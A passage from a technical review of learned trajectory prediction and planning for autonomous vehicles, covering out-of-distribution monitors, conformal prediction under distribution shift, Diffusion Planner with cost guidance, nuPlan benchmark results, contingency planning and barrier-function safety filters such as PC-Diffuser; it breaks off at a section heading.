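An earlier monitor from *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) came second on all three, with 77% to 88%. Likelihood does worst in the most complicated traffic, where a warning would be most useful. But the error monitor can't measure an error until the other vehicles have moved, and the full error of a four-second forecast takes four seconds to appear. It can therefore detect that a car has been driving in unfamiliar traffic for a while, but it can't be used to check a plan before the car carries it out. Even its lowest false-alarm rate, 24%, would be a nuisance on the road.

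De Vita and colleagues applied their gradient signal to a planner in a simple highway simulator, using a detector trained only on collision-free drives. One second before impact, it distinguished crashes from safe drives with a ranking accuracy of 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. A detector that tried to reconstruct the vehicle's movement scored 64.3% and 85.1%. The gradient signal did much better here than on *Shifts*, where it scored 71.0%, but the tasks differ, since a drive one second from a crash may already look abnormal, whereas a drive through a new city may be uneventful.

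### Calibration and conformal prediction

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, regions assigned a 90% chance of containing another car should contain that car nine times out of ten. Many warning scores are not meant to be calibrated. *AutoAgent0* describes its score, computed from a planner's top 32 candidates, as a heuristic rather than a calibrated probability of failure.

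Good calibration doesn't guarantee good driving. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares planners on nuPlan that use different forecasters. Over eight seconds, two learned forecasters had the same calibration error, 0.13, but the planners using them had closed-loop scores of 55 and 79. Calibration is an average over many forecasts, so a forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still make errors where they most affect the planner.

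Conformal prediction produces calibrated regions with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded scenes that the forecaster did not train on, and wants a circle around each forecast position that contains the true position 90% of the time. The engineer measures the 99 errors, sorts them and uses the 90th smallest as the radius. If the next scene is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list, so the circle has at least a 90% chance of containing the true position. This works for any forecaster, though less accurate ones produce larger circles.

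The same procedure can set the threshold of a likelihood alarm so that the alarm goes off in at most 10% of familiar scenes, but this doesn't limit how many dangerous plans the alarm misses.

Valid circles can still be too large to use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the method to nuScenes with a forecaster that assumes constant speed and heading. The radius grows from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds. A planner that had to avoid a circle 54 metres across could hardly ever enter a junction. A better forecaster would need smaller circles. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, comes close to its 95% target on new highway data with regions that are compact at short range.

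The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because an error from a new kind of scene is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions for pedestrians still covered 90.9% of cases, on average, in places left out of the forecaster's training. But the calibration used half of the recordings from each new place, and a car arriving somewhere for the first time has no such recordings. In a second test, regions calibrated on slow traffic covered 99.8% of cases in fast traffic, which was easier to predict. Regions calibrated on the easier traffic would probably cover too few cases in the harder traffic.

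Robust versions enlarge the regions to allow for any shift up to a stated size. One such correction, in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, achieved 90.5% coverage when the calibration data contained only straight driving and the test only turns. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a car passing two moving obstacles in ten environments that differed from the original. They measured how fast the obstacles drifted sideways, used a diffusion model to generate matching calibration data, and added a margin for the model's errors. This kept coverage at the 90% target and nearly eliminated collisions. Without the margin, the generated data were not enough to prevent collisions.

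Standard conformal prediction led to frequent collisions when the car planned once and followed the plan to the end. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage got worse, so some of the safety came from feedback rather than the prediction regions. Setting the margin also requires knowing how large the shift can be. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be determined without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from data on the same or similar conditions, which may not exist for the flooded street.

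The planner can also cause a shift itself, because other people react to the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. Regions calibrated only once had a coverage target of 90%, but their actual coverage fell to nearly zero. Leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car. A robust version kept its coverage by limiting how much each change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path, but it had to start from a radius already known to be safe. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly as the car and other road users adapt to each other. This raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two or three road users. An engineer who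 adjusts a planner to go sooner at the left turn would likewise need new calibration data, because oncoming drivers may respond differently.

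## Sampling and steering whole plans: Diffusion Planner

A planner that searches for the most likely trajectory can end up at a false peak, or at a plan unlike anything a person would drive. A diffusion model avoids the search by sampling a whole plan from the learned distribution. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a planner, called Diffusion Planner. It takes in detected objects and a map, not camera images, and generates trajectories for the ego vehicle and its ten nearest neighbours together. Engineers can steer it without retraining by adding penalties, such as one for coming close to other cars.

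### From noise to an eight-second plan

Each plan covers eight seconds at ten positions a second. For each of the 11 vehicles and each of the 80 moments, it gives two coordinates and the sine and cosine of the heading, which makes 3,520 numbers in all. Call the recorded version x₀. Training begins by adding noise to it:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and t is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (almost pure noise), not time on the road. As t rises, σₜ grows and αₜ = √(1 − σₜ²) shrinks, so noise gradually replaces the recording.

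A network μ receives the noisy trajectories, the noise level and a description C of the scene, and learns to predict the clean trajectories. Training minimises a squared error:

loss = average of ‖μ(xₜ, t, C) − x₀‖².

Squared error left the car standing across the oncoming lane in the left turn, halfway between waiting (0 metres) and going (20 metres). It does less harm in Diffusion Planner because the network predicts at many noise levels. Zheng and colleagues rescale forward distances by subtracting 10 metres and dividing by 20, so waiting becomes −0.5 and going becomes 0.5. Suppose the noisy value is 0.3. If the noise level σ is 0.9, it is almost as likely to come from waiting as from going, and the best prediction is 10.8 metres. If σ is 0.2, it almost certainly comes from going, and the best prediction is 20.0 metres.

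To produce a plan, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the clean trajectories, the program moves part of the way towards them, and the process repeats at a lower noise level. The first predictions are close to the average of waiting and going. The random starting point then pushes the sample towards one of the two, and the later steps move it the rest of the way. Diffusion Planner uses ten steps, which take about 0.05 seconds in total on one graphics processor.

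The network's prediction also supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy trajectories:

∇ log qₜ(xₜ) ≈ (αₜμ − xₜ) / σₜ².

The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest. In the example with σ = 0.2, it is about +4.7, which points towards going. The network can learn this direction without anyone computing the density.

### Guidance

Guidance adds the gradient of a cost to the denoising steps. Let q be the learned distribution and E(x) a cost that is low for plans the engineer wants. The target is a new distribution:

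p(x) ∝ q(x) e^(−E(x)).

A plan with a cost of 3 keeps about 5% of its weight, relative to a plan that costs nothing. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log p = log q − E + constant, and the constant vanishes from the gradient:

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x) − ∇E(x).

So the program only has to subtract the gradient of the cost from the score. The sum has the same form as the planning equation of Deep Imitative Models, with −E in place of the log goal likelihood. But a diffusion planner draws a sample from the combined distribution, while Deep Imitative Models looks for its peak.

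This equation holds for clean trajectories, but the program needs a gradient at every noise level. The exact cost of a noisy trajectory is

Eₜ(xₜ) = −log (average of e^(−E(x₀))),

where the average runs over all the clean trajectories that could lie behind xₜ, weighted by how probable they are. Computing it would take many samples at every step. Zheng and colleagues instead use E(μ(xₜ, t, C)), the cost of the network's single prediction.

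At low noise the two are nearly the same. At high noise the prediction is an average of different manoeuvres, and it can have a cost that none of them has. In the left turn, waiting and going early might both avoid collisions, so the exact guidance would be zero. Their average leaves the car across the oncoming lane, where the collision cost is high. The gradient of that cost can push the sample towards waiting or towards going, although both have the same collision cost.

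In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) consider the approximation typically reliable only near the end of denoising. Their alternative uses the cost to adjust the predicted clean trajectory in small, slightly random steps, keeping it close to the original prediction. It then adds noise back at a lower level and continues, so later steps can undo early mistakes. However, the method treats the possible clean trajectories as a single Gaussian around the prediction, so it still doesn't represent waiting and going as separate options. Pal and colleagues illustrate it only with a target speed and leave collision avoidance to future work.

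Zheng and colleagues define four cost functions, which penalise closeness to the predicted positions of other vehicles, distance outside the drivable area, departures from a target speed, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An engineer can read such formulas and find mistakes in them. For example, the comfort formula as printed penalises jerk below the limit instead of above it, which contradicts the paper's description and is presumably a misprint.

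A missing cost is harder to notice. In one of the paper's examples, only the collision cost was switched on, and the car swerved off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. With the drivable-area cost added, the car stayed on the road and still avoided the vehicle. The prior had learned from drivers who almost never leave the road, so it should have made the swerve unlikely, but the collision cost outweighed it, as a strong enough goal did in the misplaced waypoint example.

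### nuPlan scores

Three sets of nuPlan scenarios are commonly used: Val14 (1,118 scenarios), Test14 (261) and Test14-hard (272 difficult scenarios). The table gives closed-loop scores with replayed traffic first and reacting traffic second. PlanTF is a learned planner that uses a transformer, like Diffusion Planner, but is not a diffusion model. PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner from the tests by Dauner and colleagues.

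| Planner | Val14 | Test14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 / 76.95 | 85.62 / 79.58 | 69.70 / 61.61 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 / 82.80 | 89.19 / 82.93 | 75.99 / 69.22 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 / 92.12 | 90.05 / 91.63 | 65.08 / 75.19 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.26 / 92.90 | 94.80 / 91.75 | 78.87 / 82.00 |
| Replay of the human driver | 93.53 / 80.32 | 94.03 / 75.86 | 85.96 / 68.80 |

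(The 69.22 is as listed in *FlowDrive* (2025), and the 94.80 as listed by Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CoPlanner*.)

Diffusion Planner beats PlanTF by 3 to 8 points in every column. Without refinement, it beats PDM-Closed only on the hard scenarios with replayed traffic, and it is 6 to 9 points behind with reacting traffic. The refinement step closes that gap. It shifts the planned trajectory by various offsets, scores each version with PDM-Closed's method and picks the best. According to *CaRL* (2025), PDM-Closed scores its proposals with a measure similar to nuPlan's own, so refinement partly optimises for the test. With reacting traffic on Val14, refinement adds 10 points to Diffusion Planner's score, which puts it less than a point above PDM-Closed.

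Part of PDM-Closed's lead may also come from the benchmark, whose reacting cars follow the same IDM formula PDM-Closed is built on. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with more realistic traffic and finds that rule-based planners lose their advantage. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the learned planners on 200 hours of driving by a small delivery vehicle, which often uses bike lanes. For this vehicle, Diffusion Planner scored 92.08 and PlanTF 90.89, while PDM-Closed, whose settings were adapted only to the vehicle's size, scored 80.95.

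Diffusion Planner's lead over PlanTF is less certain than it looks in the table. When Zhong and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on their own selection of about a million recordings, it scored 75.30 on Val14 with reacting traffic and fell below PlanTF on all three sets under that condition. Pal and colleagues trained on a million scenes and came within a tenth of a point of both published Val14 scores. But on Test14 with reacting traffic, their version trained on 650,000 scenes scored 68.74, while the one trained on 250,000 scored 76.55. The results of single training runs can evidently differ by more than the gap between the two planners.

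The training data also mattered more than the choice of a diffusion model. Before training, Zheng and colleagues randomly shift the ego vehicle's recorded position, heading, speed and acceleration, then draw a smooth curve that rejoins the recorded trajectory two seconds later, so the network has examples of recovering from small errors. Without these examples, the Test14 score with replayed traffic fell from 89.19 to 76.53, which is 9 points below PlanTF. With the random shifts but not the smooth curve, the score was 83.78. Learning a full distribution over trajectories therefore did little by itself to prevent compounding error.

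Zheng and colleagues withhold the car's own speed and acceleration from the network. When they supplied both, along with the turning rate, the score fell to 78.65. They suspect that the network then learns shortcuts. A car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so the network can predict the recording well from the car's current motion while ignoring the road, much as it could from the dashboard light in the causal-confusion example.

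Later planners have improved on these results, and not all of the gain required a new kind of model. *FlowDrive* raised Diffusion Planner's score on Val14 with reacting traffic from 82.38 to 84.86 just by drawing training scenes more evenly from different kinds of manoeuvre. This may also help with a weakness that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Diffusion Planner tends not to make large sideways movements, which they attribute to training recordings that consist mostly of straight driving. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. It scored 61.82 on a set of interaction-heavy scenes, against Diffusion Planner's 52.90, and 43.57 against 26.20 when a pedestrian crossed illegally.

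*ExecDiffuser* averages 85.62 across the table's six columns, compared with 81.60 for Diffusion Planner and 84.49 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. So a learned planner can now match the rule-based one on this benchmark. On interPlan, a harder test of interaction, *ExecDiffuser* scores 38.35 and Diffusion Planner 24.71, but *FlowDrive* reports 41.23 for PDM-Closed.

### How well does guidance work?

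Zheng and colleagues demonstrate guidance only in individual scenes. Besides the swerve, they plot a car that holds a requested speed between 10 and 14 metres per second, a car that brakes more gently with the comfort cost, and several collisions and road departures that guidance prevents. These scenes show that guidance can change a plan as intended, but the paper doesn't report collision rates with and without guidance over a whole benchmark, so we can't tell how often guidance works or how often it makes a good plan worse.

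The nuPlan scores don't fill this gap because they probably describe the planner without guidance. *CaRL* notes that the public code for Diffusion Planner did not include the guidance terms, and reports that the planner scores about 10 points below PDM-Closed in reacting traffic, similar to the difference in the table.

Later papers report some aggregate results, but most of them mix guidance with other changes. *G2DP* (2026) guides a diffusion planner with a grid that marks where other vehicles will be, and its best version scores 8.4 points higher than Diffusion Planner on Test14-hard with reacting traffic. But that result compares two complete planners, and the paper compares the same network with and without guidance only in pictures.

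*Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the weights of its collision and speed costs to the scene and scores 91.83 on nuPlan. With the weights fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 80.70. This 11-point difference shows that guidance can be sensitive to its weights. Measuring the benefit of guidance itself would require a result with guidance switched off.

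*GuidedWAM* (2026) offers the most direct comparison. It adds guidance to several trained driving models on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans from recorded scenes. Used alone, a cost for driving outside the route's lanes changed the overall score by less than a point. Added to a drivable-area cost, it raised the score by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The share of plans with the right driving direction rose by 1 to 4 points in the benchmark's second stage, but one comfort measure fell by 4 to 11 points. A third cost, for keeping to the lane, brought no further gain on two of the three models because it acted on every plan, including those that were already fine. This result supports Zheng and colleagues' recommendation to use costs that act only when something is about to go wrong.

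Guidance had a larger effect when Pal and colleagues used it adversarially, to make a neighbouring vehicle cut in and brake in 25 hand-picked Val14 scenes. Diffusion Planner's score fell from 80.49 to 67.29, and its at-fault collisions rose from 4% to 23%. Their own improved planner's score fell further, from 84.65 to 53.96. Both planners responded only by braking and never tried to steer around the other vehicle.

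Guidance costs are soft constraints, so the sampler can still return a plan that violates them. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), which adds hard constraints to Diffusion Planner, reports 68 Val14 scenes in which the unconstrained planner collides.

### What an engineer can inspect

An engineer can sample many plans for the same scene and plot them. Each plan includes predicted trajectories for neighbouring vehicles, so the plot of a left turn also shows the assumption behind it, such as that the oncoming car will slow down. The engineer can then easily compare that assumption with what the car does.

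A plan's likelihood is much harder to compute with a diffusion model than with the flow in Deep Imitative Models, which needs only one pass. It requires tracing the plan back to noise through many small steps and adding up how much the network stretches or squeezes the space at each one, which takes a lot of computation with 3,520 numbers. Zheng and colleagues do not report likelihoods, so their planner has no counterpart to the two scores that explained why Deep Imitative Models chose plan A over plan B.

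Counting samples is a reasonable substitute. If the car goes in 70 of 100 samples and waits in 30, the model's probability of going is about 70%. Unlike a density, this share does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and a tiny false peak hardly affects it. But counting can miss rare options. A manoeuvre with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

Diffusion Planner also samples at low temperature, which shrinks the random noise to make the plans steadier. The temperature is 0.5 in normal use and 0.1 with refinement. Suppose the car goes instead of waiting whenever one of the starting noise values exceeds 0.52, which happens 30% of the time at full noise. If the temperature multiplies that value, the car goes 15% of the time at 0.5 and less than once in ten million plans at 0.1. An engineer who looked only at samples drawn at 0.1 would conclude that the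 model had learned only to wait.

Zheng and colleagues turned off low-temperature sampling when they demonstrated the variety of the planner's plans. At one intersection, the sampled plans turned left, turned right and went straight when the planner had no route, and followed the route left when it had one. The demonstration does not cover the choice between waiting and going, which a route leaves open.

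### Seeing a merge and making one

Generating all the vehicles' trajectories together lets the planner account for other cars making room. In a conventional system, a forecaster predicts the other cars first and the planner treats the forecast as fixed, so the ego car may wait forever even when others would make room. *JPPD* (2026) argues that joint generation leaves open whether another vehicle passes first or second while the ego plan takes shape. It reports only a modest overall gain, mostly from rare interactions, because a fixed forecast is good enough in most easy scenes.

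A joint distribution can be dangerous because it describes what happened together in the recordings, which may differ from what the ego vehicle can cause. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 occasions on which a driver wanted to merge in front of another car. The other car yielded in 30% of them, and drivers merged in 90% of those cases and 10% of the rest.

| | Driver merged | Driver stayed | Total |
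|---|---|---|---|
| Other car yielded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Other car did not yield | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The other car yielded in 270 of the 340 merges (79%), so it would also yield in 79% of a perfect joint model's samples in which the ego vehicle merges. But most drivers in the data merged because the other car was already making room. If the ego vehicle merges every time, and merging does not change what the other car does, the other car will yield only 30% of the time. The planner would predict that the other car fails to yield in 21% of merges, but the actual rate would be 70%.

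A collision cost makes the estimate worse. Suppose it adds a cost of 3 to every sample in which both cars take the gap. Those samples keep only 5% of their weight, so the other car now yields in 98.7% of the reweighted merges. This removes most of the predicted collisions without making the real driver any more likely to yield. The gradient in Zheng and colleagues' formula also covers all the vehicles at once. Unless the software holds the other cars fixed, guidance can reduce the predicted collisions by moving them out of the way.

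Frequent replanning limits the harm if the other car fails to slow down, because the next plan starts from that car's actual position and the ego vehicle can still brake if it has room. The recorded merges are also a better guide to what will happen if the model's inputs show the other car already slowing, which the human driver could see.

People do respond to a merging car, so the true figure may not be 30% either, and the table can't determine it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a model that predicts the consequences of each action can't be used to infer how the world would respond to an action nobody took unless we add assumptions about what causes what.

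In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) studied the problem for forecasters that take the ego vehicle's plan as an input. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car heading for the same point, each 15 metres away, at 8 and 5 metres per second respectively. The robot car then accelerated hard to get there first. A forecast conditioned on the robot car's whole plan predicted that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. In 10,000 runs of the same plan, the human driver sometimes failed to yield, and often began to brake much later than the forecast implied.

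The forecast goes wrong because it uses the ego vehicle's later actions to predict what other drivers do earlier. In ordinary traffic, a driver who completes an aggressive merge has usually seen the other car slow down first, so a model given the merge as input predicts the slowing. But real drivers react only to what the ego vehicle has done so far. This suggests checking that the later part of the ego vehicle's plan does not improve a forecast of what the others do earlier.

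Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, on the nuScenes recordings. They split the six-second plan into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. The first part reduced the final-position error by 3.3 centimetres. The second and third parts, which come after those two seconds and should have had no effect, reduced it by 1.2 and 1.1 centimetres. The averages are small partly because cars in most scenes barely interact.

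Blocking the one input channel that summarised the whole plan brought the last two figures to zero. The corrected model's forecasts were about as accurate in distance as before, but they gave lower likelihoods to what the other vehicles actually did. Its log-likelihood was only 4.8% better than that of a forecaster without the ego plan, compared with 13.4% for the original model. A benchmark based on recordings would therefore rank the original, flawed model higher.

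Diffusion Planner seems open to the same leak, because it denoises all eight seconds of every trajectory together and nothing in its design stops the end of the ego plan from influencing the start of a neighbour's trajectory. Passing the test would not be enough, because a planner can also condition predictions on plans that no recorded driver tried. Tang and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar plans, citing the ensemble of Filos and colleagues.

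### Contingency planning

Another answer is to plan for more than one possible response from the other cars. *Contingencies from Observations* extends the flow from Deep Imitative Models to several cars. The model computes positions one step at a time, and each car's next position depends on all the cars' past positions but not their future ones. The planner chooses the ego vehicle's noise values and leaves those of the other cars random.

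Fixing the noise values doesn't fix the trajectory. If the oncoming car slows down, the network's next correction changes and the ego vehicle goes; if it keeps coming, the same noise values make the ego vehicle wait. The planner looks for the values with the best average over the other car's possible behaviour:

best plan = the noise values z that maximise the average of [log prior + log goal likelihood + log constraint].

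The paper compares this with a planner that also chooses the other car's noise values. That planner is overconfident because it can pick values that make the other car yield. Another planner commits to one fixed trajectory that must be acceptable whatever the other car does, and a third models only the ego vehicle, as Deep Imitative Models does. Each planner drove 30 times in each of three CARLA scenarios, in places it had not trained on. The table counts the drives that were as quick as an expert's and had no near-collision.

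| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent plan | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Also chooses for the other car | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| One fixed trajectory | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Models only the ego vehicle | 16 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

All four planners reached their destination in at least 29 of the 30 left turns, so success rate alone would not have distinguished them. The planner with a fixed trajectory always let the oncoming car pass. The overconfident one had a near-collision every time the other car did not yield. The contingent planner edged into the junction to see whether the other driver would give way, then turned or waited.

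The differences are large, but the test suited the method. The researchers built the scenarios so that the best action depends on the other driver's response. They also trained on scripted drives through the same three scenarios, and these drives included every outcome. Ordinary recordings contain few cases where a driver edges out and the other driver doesn't yield, so a model would have less to learn from.

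*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls this approach active because the ego vehicle's actions influence the others, and contrasts it with passive planning, which prepares for several fixed forecasts. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* warns that active planning can make the ego vehicle too aggressive, because predicting how others respond to each candidate plan treats the ego vehicle as the leader and everyone else as followers. Game-theoretic planners model each driver as reasoning about the others, but they need assumptions about what the other drivers want.

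Zhong and colleagues bring contingency planning to diffusion with CoPlanner, which generates three versions of the first four seconds and continues each into three different futures. It scores every candidate plan in all three futures that share its beginning and picks the one with the best average. Without refinement, CoPlanner scored 79.00 on Val14 with reacting traffic, compared with 75.30 for the Diffusion Planner they had retrained on the same data. Most of that gain can't come from hedging between futures, because with refinement on, scoring plans against several futures gave 93.13 and the ordinary four-second scoring gave 92.95.

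One reason may be that CoPlanner branches too late. The shared four seconds include the movements of the other cars as well as the ego vehicle's, so within each version the oncoming driver's first response is the same in every future. In the left turn, four seconds is about as long as it takes to enter the junction and meet the oncoming car. The average also gives every future the same weight, however unlikely. Zhong and colleagues name both the fixed branching time and the missing probabilities as limitations.

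## Adding collision constraints to a learned planner: PC-Diffuser

Guidance makes collisions less likely but can't rule them out. If half of a planner's samples would crash without guidance, almost 5% still crash with a collision cost of 3. Engineers can raise the cost, but strong guidance can make the driving worse. The planner in *G2DP*, for example, generally scored lower when the guidance strength rose from 0.5 to 0.8 or more.

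*PC-Diffuser* (March 2026) takes a stricter approach by adding a safety filter to Diffusion Planner. The filter changes any proposed plan that breaks a stated safety condition. The condition uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory for keeping a machine within a set of safe states.

### The barrier condition

The engineer chooses a function h of the car's state that is zero or positive when the car is safe and negative when it isn't. For a single obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest distance the engineer will accept. The safe set is all states where h ≥ 0.

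Checking that h is positive isn't enough, because a car with 1 metre to spare at 15 metres per second is in the safe set but about to leave it. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The rate constant α limits how quickly the gap h may shrink. The gap may shrink faster when it is large, and at h = 0 it cannot shrink at all. If the car starts with a gap of h₀ and meets the condition at every moment, the gap after t seconds is at least h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theorem, taken from earlier work in control theory. A filter searches for the action closest to the planner's own that meets the condition, so it changes nothing when the plan already meets it.

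Suppose the obstacle is stationary, the spare gap is 10 metres and α is 0.5 per second. The gap shrinks at the car's speed v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 10, or v ≤ 5 metres per second. When the spare gap is down to 5 metres, the limit is 2.5 metres per second. If the car always drives at the limit, the spare gap is 3.7 metres after two seconds and 1.4 metres after four.

### What the proof takes for granted

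The theorem applies to the h that the software computes, which may differ from the true value. If the obstacle's predicted position is 4 metres too far away, the filter computes a gap of 14 metres instead of 10 and permits 7 metres per second. A car that keeps driving at the filter's limit always meets the condition for the computed h, but it uses up the real gap after 2.5 seconds while still moving at 2 metres per second.

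The vehicle model also matters, because the example assumes that the car can change speed at will, while a real controller can only accelerate and brake. With α at 0.5, staying within the limit from 10 metres away takes ordinary braking of 2.5 metres per second squared. With α at 2, the filter would permit 20 metres per second at the same distance, and staying within the limit would then take braking of 40 metres per second squared, about four times what tyres can manage on a dry road.

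Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, use a stricter condition that takes this into account. When a program computes the motion step by step, the acceleration it chooses now first changes the car's position two steps later, so a condition on the next gap alone can't constrain it. They apply the barrier rule twice, first to the gap and then to the margin by which the car meets the first condition. For the stationary obstacle, the continuous version with the same α in both places is

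acceleration ≤ α²h − 2αv.

With α at 0.5, a car travelling at 5 metres per second has to start braking when the gap falls below 20 metres. Under the simpler rule, it could hold that speed until the gap fell to 10 metres.

The self-driving car must also be able to meet the condition. If the obstacle is an oncoming car at 6 metres per second, the gap shrinks at v + 6, and with 10 metres to spare the condition requires v ≤ −1, so the self-driving car would have to reverse. Jang and colleagues' proof requires a permitted action that satisfies the condition at every step, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that such an action always exists for their barriers.

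### How PC-Diffuser corrects a plan

PC-Diffuser corrects the clean trajectory that Diffusion Planner's network predicts for the ego vehicle at each denoising step.

PC-Diffuser first identifies which neighbouring vehicles are critical. A vehicle is critical if the predicted trajectories bring h to a set threshold or below, and it stays critical for the rest of the denoising. This keeps the filter from braking for parked cars or traffic in a separate lane.

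To compute h, PC-Diffuser represents each vehicle as a capsule, a rectangle with semicircular ends, and measures the distance between capsules. If it used circles instead, a car 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide would need a radius of 2.6 metres, and two cars side by side in the centres of 3.5-metre lanes would seem to overlap. Capsules 2 metres wide leave 1.5 metres between them.

A predicted trajectory is a list of positions and headings that a car may be unable to follow. PC-Diffuser therefore uses a bicycle model to simulate a controller tracking the trajectory. The model treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and computes its motion from its speed and steering angle. At each moment, the controller proposes an acceleration and a steering angle. The filter keeps the steering angle but changes the speed to the closest value that meets the barrier condition for the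 critical vehicles.

In a left turn, the car follows much the same curve but arrives later. The paper shows one such turn, into a congested road with two oncoming vehicles. A rival method that could also change the steering swerved into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned.

The program then adds noise back to the corrected trajectory, at a lower level than before, and passes it to the next denoising step. There, the network can adjust the rest of the plan and its forecasts of the neighbours to account for the delay.

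### SafeDiffuser: safe positions, undrivable plans

SafeDiffuser, an earlier method by Xiao and colleagues, also uses barrier functions during denoising but guarantees something different. Barrier functions normally limit how a machine's state changes over time, whereas SafeDiffuser uses them to limit how each planned position changes from one denoising step to the next. The plan starts as noise, so some of its positions may lie inside obstacles. Each step moves the positions towards the set of safe positions while changing them as little as possible, and by the last step they should all be in that set.

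The proof covers each position separately, not the movement between them. Suppose one position is just short of a parked truck and the next, a tenth of a second later, is 10 metres further on, just beyond it. Both positions are safe, but the car would have to drive through the truck at 100 metres per second. Xiao and colleagues describe a related fault, the local trap, in which a position gets stuck on the edge of an obstacle, far from the position before it. Two of their three versions relax the condition early in the denoising to avoid such traps. They also note that a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions could keep the car safe between planned positions.

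The preprint *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method works for the positions themselves. In one test, a simulated walking robot had to stay below a roof, and a safety score of zero or more meant that it did. The plain diffusion model scored −9.4, compared with −0.6 with guidance and 0 with the barrier condition. In a maze, the barrier versions came within rounding error of zero on both constraints tested. The barrier condition lowered the average task score from 1.02 to about 0.8, while guidance lowered it to 0.50 and still did not meet the constraints. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between planning and control.

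Jang and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the mismatch between denoising and driving, because such methods correct intermediate plans that the robot never carries out. Their planner generates one step of the trajectory for each step the robot moves, and filters only the action the robot is about to take. They tested it on navigation, racing and legged robots, but not in traffic.

### Results in scenes where the base planner crashed

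The main test of PC-Diffuser uses 68 nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic. The scores are on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Method | Collision rate | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 100% | 0 |
| With guidance away from other vehicles | 74.29% | 15 |
| With SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.57% to 88.57% | 7 to 15 |
| With barrier conditions in a trajectory optimiser | 79.29% | 10 |
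| With PC-Diffuser's filter at the last denoising step only | 16.91% | 47 |
| Full PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 59 |

PC-Diffuser crashed in 7 of the 68 scenes. The 100% in the first row is not Diffusion Planner's usual collision rate. The researchers ran that planner on the Val14 scenarios and kept only the scenes in which it crashed, about 6% of the total. Almost any change to the planner would avoid some of these crashes, and no change could make the rate worse. The fair comparison is with the other methods, which still crashed in at least 74% of scenes. (Their percentages are fractions of 70 rather than 68, so the sets may have differed slightly, but two scenes can't explain a gap this large.)

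A test set made up of one planner's crashes also can't show whether the filter causes new crashes in other scenes. If it caused a collision in 2% of the other 1,050 scenes, that would add 21 crashes. The ordinary nuPlan scores are somewhat reassuring, because with the filter, Diffusion Planner's score rose from 83 to 88 on all of Val14 and from 69 to 78 on Test14-hard. About 3.6 of the 5 points on Val14 come from the crash scenes, which are 6% of the total and gained an average of 59 points each. The filter doesn't seem to have lowered the average score in the remaining scenes, though it may have caused crashes in a few of them that were offset by gains in others.

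SafeDiffuser's poor result makes sense because its guarantee doesn't require a plan that a car can follow. In the left turn described above, its plan avoided the other vehicles but was physically impossible. When the researchers replaced PC-Diffuser's tracking controller with a method that ignores the car's dynamics, the collision rate rose from 10.29% to 21.32%.

### Why collisions remain

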